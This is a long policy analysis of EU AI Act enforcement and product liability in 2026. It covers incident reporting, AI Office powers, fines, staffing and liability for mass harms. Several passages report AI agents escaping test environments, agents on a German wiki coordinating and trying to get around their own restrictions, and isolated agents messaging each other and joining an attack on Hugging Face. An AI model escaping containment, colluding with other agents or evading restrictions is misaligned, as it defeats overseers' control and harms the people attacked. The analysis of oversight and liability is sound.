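On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI's briefing counted as a report, the company may well have met the five-day deadline. But a briefing might leave out information that the Code requires in a report, and the official left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

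Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. One question is whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. By mid-October the Commission had not found any breach of the Act. The duties already applied in July, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August.

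Two other incidents involving OpenAI suggest that companies do not yet know how serious an incident must be before they have to report it. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over pages of a German wiki. It also confirmed that month that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about the threshold.

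### When many agents act together

Tests of a single agent can miss the danger seen on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a noticeboard. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The agents stored results, sent each other links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions.

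The attack on Hugging Face was similar in part. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files during the test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

A developer that tests one agent at a time might see nothing wrong in either case. A note that one agent leaves on a wiki is a nuisance, but if three thousand agents read each other's notes, a trick that only one of them discovered can spread to the others.

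The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research on systemic risk in finance, which is mainly about how the parts of a system interact. A widely cited definition from that field describes systemic risk as the breakdown of an entire system rather than of its individual parts. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose a separate category for failures that involve several models at once.

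Suppose that twenty banks use trading agents built on six different models. A false report of a bank failure appears online, and all the agents sell the same bonds within seconds because they learned from similar data. Each agent reacts reasonably to the information it has, but together they start a panic. No provider could have seen this in tests of its own model, and the models need not be especially advanced. The risk might therefore not be systemic in the AI Act's sense, although it would be in the ordinary sense.

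*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the difficulty to three assumptions in the Act's design: that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that it is obvious who holds each duty. Agents weaken all three. The model may come from one company, the agent software from another and the tools from several more, while the business that uses the agent decides what it may do. Each of these companies has information that the others need to prevent harm.

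They illustrate the problem of unstable risks with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but testing the agent in one office was a poor guide to how it would behave in another.

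Gardhouse and colleagues also find that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. They consider the Act's human oversight rules poorly suited to systems designed to work with little human involvement. They are more positive about the Code of Practice, which requires extensive measures against misuse.

The Code also partly covers interaction, since it lists collusion and conflict with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory such as OpenAI therefore has good reason to test what happens when a thousand copies of its own agent can communicate, which is a plausible scenario after the events of 2026.

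The Code is much less helpful when the agents belong to different companies. OpenAI cannot easily test its agents against unreleased ones from Google, and competitors have little reason to share their findings. In the trading example, the AI Office could receive a careful report from each of the six providers without learning that their models react in the same way. Discovering this would require testing the models together, and the Act does not give any provider that task.

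### Is the Act enough? The dispute of October 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. Arab 48 reports that she says the Act can keep up with new developments because its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. She also pointed to the scientific panel's advice and the guidance companies receive on evaluating their models. According to Jahangir, she said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin in October that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

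In his interview with Jahangir, Uuk calls the start of the Commission's enforcement powers in August a key milestone, and notes that these powers range from requesting information to imposing fines. But he reports that several members of the European Parliament think the law doesn't fully protect the public or European businesses when large developers run experiments that cause harm. One of them, Axel Voss of Germany, has complained that enforcement is too weak and that companies do too little to avoid losing control of their models.

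Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, sees part of the problem as lying outside it. According to Jahangir, Benifei was speaking about the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when several companies contribute to one AI system.

Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Soares that the recent incidents show that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate". He was criticising safeguards in general, so his comment does not show that the Act lacks the necessary powers.

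Virkkunen's position is strong for models that companies have released in the EU. The Act's rules for these models cover loss of control, and the Commission can ask how a developer isolates its agents. Her claim about the lifecycle is more doubtful for models that a company has not released and may never release, because it puts Article 55 and the guidelines above the plain words of Article 2(8). The Act offers few tools for dealing with military systems or with failures across several companies' agents.

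Legislators could settle the question about testing by amending Article 2(8) to require developers of models with systemic risk to isolate dangerous tests properly and report any escape, whether or not the model is on sale. Developers could still test any capability inside the laboratory, but they could no longer argue that an attack on someone else's computers was part of their research.

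## Can the EU enforce these duties?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to question model providers, test their models, order changes, take models off the EU market and impose fines. It cannot make a company wait for approval before releasing a model. By early December 2026 it had sent several requests for information but had announced no evaluation, formal proceeding or fine under the rules for models.

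### Who supervises what

Article 88 gives only the Commission the power to enforce model providers' duties, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. They supervise most AI systems themselves, but the July 2026 amendments to Article 75 made the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems. The table follows the Commission's account, with examples added.

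| What | Supervisor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office | The model inside ChatGPT |
| Systems built by the same company or group on its own model, with some exceptions | AI Office | ChatGPT itself |
| AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | AI Office | Grok in X |
| AI used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | A tool that sorts the Parliament's mail |
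| All other systems | National authorities | A bank's credit-scoring tool |

One product can therefore have two supervisors. If a waterworks buys safety software that a small company has built on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model. If the authority cannot finish an investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

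Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that supervising AI models centrally avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement, where 27 national authorities have unequal resources and apply the law inconsistently. The same problem could still affect the AI systems that national authorities supervise.

According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system. Under the articles on models, the Office relies instead on documents and access to the model.

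### From a question to a recall

Suppose the company in the earlier example has released its new assistant, and the AI Office reads in the Model Report that the tests for cyber offence lasted four days. Under the Code, tests for most risks should last at least 20 business days.

The AI Office would probably start with technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

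If the company gave evasive answers, the AI Office could formally request, under Article 91, the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, the length of which the Act does not specify. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

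The next step is an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office can test the model to check compliance if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

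Article 93 then lets the Commission require the company to take measures to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. In the example, the Commission might require the company to keep the assistant from running commands on other computers until proper tests are complete.

Article 93 complicates enforcement against catastrophic risks. The Commission can order compliance with the documentation and copyright duties whenever this is necessary and appropriate. But it can order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A Model Report that raises suspicions is not enough by itself. The article does not attach this condition to withdrawal, so in theory the Commission could take a model off the market without an evaluation. In practice, a court would probably expect strong evidence for this harsher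 measure too.

The company can avoid an order by offering commitments. If it promises to repeat the tests and limit access in the meantime, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the law. Settling is faster than a dispute, but other companies learn less about what the law requires.

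The Act doesn't prevent the AI Office from moving quickly, but a careful case takes time. Under Article 94, a provider has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. If the AI Office spent 20 working days on its own evaluation, as companies should under the Code, the two steps would take six weeks. Getting a reply to the first request, consulting the Board and arranging access would take additional time.

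### Can anything stop a release in advance?

The AI Act does not require models to be licensed, and a company that has submitted its Model Report does not have to wait for an answer. Under EU merger law, by contrast, companies must notify the Commission of a large merger and cannot complete it until the Commission clears it, which takes up to 25 working days in simple cases.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act gives this some support, since Article 92 does not mention release and providers must notify the Commission early about large training runs. However, Article 2(8) excludes testing and development from the Act, which suggests that the Commission cannot evaluate models before release. Even if the Commission is entitled to test early, the company could release the model before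 the evaluation finished.

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act also do not let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, whereas the Digital Services Act does. The Commission could try to use its power to restrict a model's availability on the day of release, arguing that the matter is too urgent for a hearing.

A late order still helps when a model runs on the company's servers, because the company can switch it off, but it may achieve almost nothing for a downloadable model, because other people already have copies.

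Before a model is released, the AI Office is left with persuasion. Providers have to notify it early, so it can ask difficult questions while the model is still in training. A company that expects years of supervision has some reason to listen, but one racing a competitor may decide to risk ignoring the Office.

Models from before August 2025 are out of reach for now, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

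### How large the fines can be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a model provider at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 99 sets the maximum at 7% or €35 million for the practices banned in Article 5.

| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum for a model provider | Maximum for breaking a ban |
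|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €35 million, or €7 million if the company counts as small or medium-sized |
| €500 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €1.4 billion |

The fixed amounts matter only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, the level at which both percentages equal the fixed sums. For a model provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine of €15 million is 15% of annual turnover, five times the maximum share for the €20 billion company.

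A fine of €600 million equals about eleven days' sales for that company. Delaying a flagship model by a month to finish its safety tests could cost more, especially if customers moved to a competitor. A company that considered only the money might therefore prefer to risk the fine. The power to withdraw a model is the stronger threat, because using it would end the company's EU sales of that model.

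The two maximum fines are also strangely out of proportion to the harms. A company whose image generator lacks adequate safeguards against fake nudes can be fined up to 7%, while one that neglects the risk of its model helping someone build a biological weapon can be fined up to 3%. One argument for this difference is that companies can recognise and avoid the banned conduct, whereas nobody yet knows exactly how much testing for biological weapons risks is enough, so a 7% fine would be harsh for an honest misjudgement. But the Commission could take honesty into account when setting the amount, so the lower maximum mostly benefits companies that were not honest.

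A model provider that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Mondaq reports, because Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all offences by model providers. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model, but those figures come from Article 99, which applies them to false information given to national authorities. Under a 1% ceiling, a company with something to hide could have faced a smaller fine for refusing to answer than for an offence that an honest answer would have revealed.

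A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Draft procedural rules from October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart this period, up to a limit of ten years, so a company could not simply wait for the deadline to pass. But a fine imposed ten years after a dangerous release would come too late to protect anyone from that model.

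### The first requests for information

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late for the first requests, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, both reported them on 26 August. The later date may reflect a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 August.

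The figure of more than 30 companies is the total for the Commission's questions on safety and copyright, although Mondaq and Euractiv connect it with copyright and training data and other reports connect it with safety. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had written to more than 30 AI companies "in two main areas", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, which quotes him in Italian. AFP reports him as saying that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

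Far fewer companies seem to have received questions about catastrophic risk. Virkkunen told Euractiv only that those contacted included some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, including how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. Most of the other recipients probably had to explain little more than their documentation and training data.

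In October the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 9 November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent both companies more questions the previous Friday. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

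She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a system built on self-reporting, because the threat of a fine can make a company report only the escapes it knows about. To learn of the others, the AI Office would have to check whether companies monitor their agents well enough.

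The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

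Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking questions. This is not unusually slow. It had no formal powers until August, and Christoph notes that none of its early proceedings under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within the first year. But AI developers may release a new flagship model in less than a year, so a decision about one model may come after most users have moved to the next.

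### Are 36 people enough?

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a reply that more than 40 people were working on AI safety, out of more than 140 in the AI Office, Pisonero Hernández reported. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the whole office at around 125. The counts may include different groups of staff, so they do not show whether the office is shrinking.

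The research group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That number is best compared with the unit's 36 staff, since much of the AI Office does other work. The unit has less than a quarter of the recommended number.

As a rough calculation, suppose 15 companies each have two models with systemic risk and update their reports twice a year. The AI Office would receive 60 reports a year. If all 36 people did nothing else, one person could spend about seven months on each report. That is plenty of time to read a report critically, but far too little to repeat the tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The same people would also have to investigate incidents, and the Omnibus has given the AI Office more systems to supervise.

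The best reply is that the AI Office does not need to repeat every test. Financial supervisors rely on auditors paid by the banks, and the Code likewise makes companies pay for outside evaluators. The Commission can call on the scientific panel's 60 experts for its own evaluations. It is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, Regnier says that the EU has access to most of the latest models and that its cybersecurity agency is among those testing them.

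This is a good argument as far as testing goes, if enough outsiders are available. Christoph warns that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess the leading models than staff in the responsible unit. Outside testing can also go wrong. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's three incidents happened after its testing partner, Irregular, misconfigured a simulation and gave the models real internet access.

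Providers have also cooperated unevenly. An AI Office official said larger providers were hesitant to share information while some smaller ones were forthcoming, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March. TVN24's *Giganci AI w dialogu z UE* reports that in May OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model, but talks with Anthropic had not got that far. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, which should make reluctance less of a problem.

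An EU legal power may still conflict with a US ban. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and that an EU official thinks this could happen again. The Commission could threaten to fine a company for refusing access, but the company might break US law by granting it, and more staff would not resolve that conflict.

The AI Office's own staff must judge whether a company's evidence is good enough, choose a remedy and defend it in court against a company that can afford more lawyers and engineers. If too few of them can do this, the Commission will probably handle one or two cases properly and leave the rest to dialogue. A small team could sensibly concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, but this might leave a dangerous model from a lesser-known developer unexamined.

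### Whether the Commission will use its powers

Most leading developers are American, and the US government objects to EU action against them. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports these remarks and an appeal from researchers and civil-society groups to use the new powers with confidence.

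The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the US on behalf of the member states. The Commission would therefore have to weigh any decision to withdraw an American model against its other interests. Benifei has called for the AI Office to have political backing, operational independence and more technical staff, according to The New Indian Express. Independence may be the hardest to provide, because the Act gives the decisions to the Commission itself.

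The Google fine suggests the Commission will accept a conflict when it has a finished case. It is less clear whether it will start one over AI safety, where the law is new and the evidence is technical. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August is early February 2027, so the proceedings Bloomberg expects would still fall within that period.

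## Who pays when AI harms many people?

From 9 December 2026, people harmed by a defective AI product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules work well when a faulty update deletes a million users' files, but badly when a criminal uses AI to attack a power grid. Businesses cannot claim, most financial losses do not count, and the victims of such an attack would have to show that the AI was defective and contributed to it. The Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made some other claims easier, and the European Parliament is divided over whether to revive it.

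### When and where the new rules start

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a directive from 1985. It originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive still applied only to products from before that date. Neither directive covered products launched on 9 December itself, so a correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

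The new rules can apply to an older AI product if it changes enough. Under recital 40, a product counts as new for this purpose if an update or the AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. A routine bug fix would not be substantial, but an update that lets a note-taking assistant from 2025 move and delete files probably would be, because it adds a new function and creates a new danger.

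Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Legal 500 reports that Spain was still at an early stage that month. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published even a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

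Delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, victims there have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Victims might also be able to sue the state for its delay.

### What counts as a product, and who is liable

The directive treats software as a product, even if it is supplied free of charge. Under its recitals, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a user's device or in the cloud, and an AI provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

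Information is not a product, which may matter a great deal for chatbots. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot tells a man the wrong dose of a medicine, its provider could argue that he too was hurt by advice. The man could reply that a journalist wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated the dose when it ran, and under recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". His argument seems stronger, but if courts reject it, the directive will not cover one of the most common ways a chatbot can hurt people.

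The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a component that made it defective. If a small company builds a health app on a large developer's model and the model causes the defect, a victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

Unlike most consumer law, the directive protects any natural person who suffers damage, including people who never bought or used the product.

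### The damage a victim can recover

Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

Victims can recover material losses resulting from such damage, including medical bills and lost income. National law determines whether they also receive money for pain and suffering. Compensation has no upper limit, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage has gone.

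The young woman whose companion chatbot deepened her depression could therefore have a claim if a doctor confirmed the harm. She would have to show a defect and a causal link, but not that the chatbot manipulated her. The woman whose loan application was refused by an algorithm has no claim under the directive, because it does not cover discrimination or pure economic loss (losing money without any injury or damage to property or data).

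### Proving the defect and the causal link

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how people can be expected to use the product, whether it keeps learning after sale, and how well it withstands hackers. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product legally safe by listing everything that might go wrong. Chatbot warnings are therefore less useful to companies under product liability law than under contract law, where a warning can lower what a customer may expect.

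The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For a complicated AI product this would often be impossible without help, so the directive offers it in stages:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
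3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The victim does not have to explain how the AI works.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. A&O Shearman reports that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities.

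The company also has defences. It can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software it controls or a missing security update. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available, whatever its own engineers knew. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this second defence and introduce new ones for specific kinds of product.

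A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### A million people lose €200 each

A company launches an AI assistant on 15 December 2026 that tidies the files on people's computers. In March, a faulty update makes it permanently delete photographs and letters. A million users each lose data that would cost €200 to restore, for a total of €200 million.

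This case fits the directive almost perfectly. The assistant is software, and lost private data is one of the listed kinds of damage. Deleting files without being asked is an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes a defect. Lost files are the kind of damage such a defect would cause. The company cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the launch, because it supplied the update. Its terms of use cannot exclude liability either.

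It might argue that nobody could have discovered the error, but this argument fails if trying the update on a few spare computers would have revealed it.

Not every user would receive €200. Someone with a free backup has no material loss. A self-employed translator who lost family photographs and client files could claim only for the photographs, because the directive excludes data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately.

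The main obstacle is that few people go to court over €200. If a million users each lost that amount and only one in a hundred sued, the company would pay €2 million instead of €200 million, which would give it little reason to test the next update properly.

### One claim for many consumers

The Representative Actions Directive, *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, lets a consumer organisation sue on behalf of everyone affected. A member state must first recognise the organisation as a "qualified entity". To sue in another country, the organisation must be non-profit, independent of anyone with an economic interest in the case, and able to show at least twelve months of public work for consumers.

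The organisation can ask for an injunction, which stops an unlawful practice, or for redress, such as compensation or a refund. It does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault to get an injunction. Redress is available only where EU or national law already provides it, so the directive lets consumers sue together but does not give them a new right to damages.

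The Product Liability Directive gives that right for the deleted files. Annex I of the Representative Actions Directive still lists the 1985 product liability rules, but references to them now count as references to the new ones.

How much the company pays depends largely on who has to sign up. Each member state decides whether its own residents must sign up or are included unless they object. People who live elsewhere must always sign up. Suppose 200,000 of the million users live in the country where the organisation sues and are all included automatically. If 5% of the other 800,000 sign up, the claim covers 240,000 people and €48 million, less than a quarter of the total damage. Organisations from several countries can sue together, which would help them find more victims.

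### Could a consumer organisation enforce Article 55?

The European Commission's *Article 110* reproduces the provision that adds the whole AI Act to the laws consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions. An organisation could therefore ask a court to stop a chatbot from using manipulation that the Act bans before it harms any user.

It is much less clear whether the organisation could rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. This route would be valuable because members of the public cannot use the AI Office's complaint form to report breaches of that article.

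The wording of the Representative Actions Directive gives the organisation a reasonable case. The directive covers infringements that "may harm" consumers' collective interests, and the people harmed by a cyberattack on a city would include consumers. A "practice" includes an omission, so a court could in principle order a company to stop offering a model it had not properly tested.

The company would have two good replies. The first is that Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on models, and that power would no longer be exclusive if courts in 27 countries could each decide what counts as adequate testing for biological weapons. The second is that Article 55 protects people as members of the public, not as consumers. The organisation could answer that Article 88 only divides the work among public authorities, since legislators would otherwise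 have excluded the model rules from Article 110.

The texts support either reading, though a national judge might well prefer to leave such a technical question to the Commission. A case would be easier to win after the Commission had found a breach. Without one, the organisation would have to argue about safety tests it had never seen, because companies need not publish their full Model Reports.

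Even an organisation that wins its case might obtain only an injunction. Article 55 does not mention compensation, so the organisation would have to seek any damages under another law.

### A criminal blacks out a region

An attacker uses a general-purpose AI assistant to find flaws in the software that controls a regional power grid and to write code that exploits them. Three million people lose electricity for four days.

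Even if the victims proved that the assistant was defective and caused the blackout, the Product Liability Directive would cover only some of the losses:

| Loss | Can the victim claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies when a home ventilator stops | Yes | Death; national law decides which relatives can claim |
| Food spoils in a family's freezer | Yes | Damage to private property |
| Meat spoils in a butcher's cold store | No | Property used only for work |
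| A factory cannot produce for four days | No | The factory's owner is a company |
| A waiter loses four days' wages | No | Pure economic loss |
| The grid operator has to replace its transformers | No | The operator is a company |

The businesses' losses could easily make up most of the total. The businesses could still sue under national law, but they would usually have to prove fault. Some countries' laws, such as Germany's, largely exclude pure economic loss in negligence cases too.

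There are good reasons for these limits. A blackout costs almost everyone in the region something, and a company that had to pay for every resulting loss could go bankrupt over a small mistake. Businesses can also insure themselves against lost production more easily than a family can replace its home. But under these limits, a company whose product helped cause a disaster may never have to pay for most of the losses.

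#### Was the assistant defective?

The family with the spoiled freezer could argue that the public is entitled to expect an assistant not to help sabotage a power grid. Under Article 13, a company's liability is not reduced when a criminal also contributed to the damage, but this rule applies only if the product is defective.

The company would say that the assistant worked as designed and that a criminal misused it, as he might have misused a laptop. The directive does take foreseeable misuse into account, but its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. The presumption of defect for obvious malfunctions helps victims even less, because recital 46 ties foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

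A breach of Article 55 might help the family, because a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage they suffered. The company could object that Article 55 imposes a duty to manage risks, not a product safety standard. The family's case would be much stronger if the assistant wrote the attack code after one simple request than if the attacker spent weeks getting around its safeguards.

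#### Did the assistant cause the blackout?

The attacker might have succeeded without any AI. Suppose, as in the earlier nerve-agent example, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with a leading model. Of every five successful attackers who used the model, one would have succeeded anyway. The probability that the model made the difference is:

(5% − 1%) ÷ 5% = 80%

A court could reasonably call that likely. With an older model that raised the chance only from 1% to 1.2%, the same calculation gives about 17%, which is too low to call likely. In a real case, nobody would know these percentages precisely, and each side's experts would disagree about them.

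The family first has to know which model the attacker used. A court can order a company to disclose his conversations with its assistant, but only if the family has identified the company and shown that its claim is plausible. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no record anywhere.

The family might do better to sue the maker of the grid's control software, because the directive applies more readily to the product that was attacked than to the AI that helped the attacker. Recital 55 directly addresses hackers who exploit a flaw in a product, and keeps the manufacturer fully liable if the flaw made the product less safe than the public could expect.

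Victims could recover even less after an accident in testing. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and caused the same blackout, its developer could argue that it had never placed the agent on the EU market or put it into service there, which is a complete defence. Recital 49 also protects a company if someone else removed the product from the manufacturing process against the company's will, which could protect a developer whose unreleased model was stolen.

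### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 for fault-based claims. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* notes that the proposal covered damage to companies and organisations as well as individuals. The Product Liability Directive does not cover claims by businesses.

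According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal had two main parts. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and they would have presumed a causal link in certain cases. A claimant who proved that a company had breached a duty and that the AI's output had caused the damage would not have had to prove that the breach led to the output. Claimants often cannot prove that link because it requires knowing what goes on inside the model.

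The proposal would have helped a company whose warehouse robot went wrong because of careless training, but it would have done little for the factory in the blackout. The assistant is not a high-risk system, so the factory could not have used the new disclosure rules. The factory would still have had to prove that the assistant's output caused the blackout. A recital also excluded damage caused by a human act when the AI had only supplied information or advice.

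A September 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on liability for all software, which would have come closer to covering the factory.

The proposal had met resistance from the start. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reports that Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who was drafting the consumer committee's opinion, rejected the whole text. In May his committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, saying it did not expect governments to agree, and in December the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to take the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs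 Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

Fault-based claims over AI have therefore gone back to national law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. The withdrawal is only partly good for companies, because it removed a common set of rules but left their liability in place. A firm that sells its AI in ten countries has to know ten sets of rules on fault. Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, argues in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that businesses need legal certainty and will get fragmentation instead.

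### The split of October 2026

The Hugging Face attack revived the argument over liability. In a debate on global AI rules on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen openly disagreed about it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

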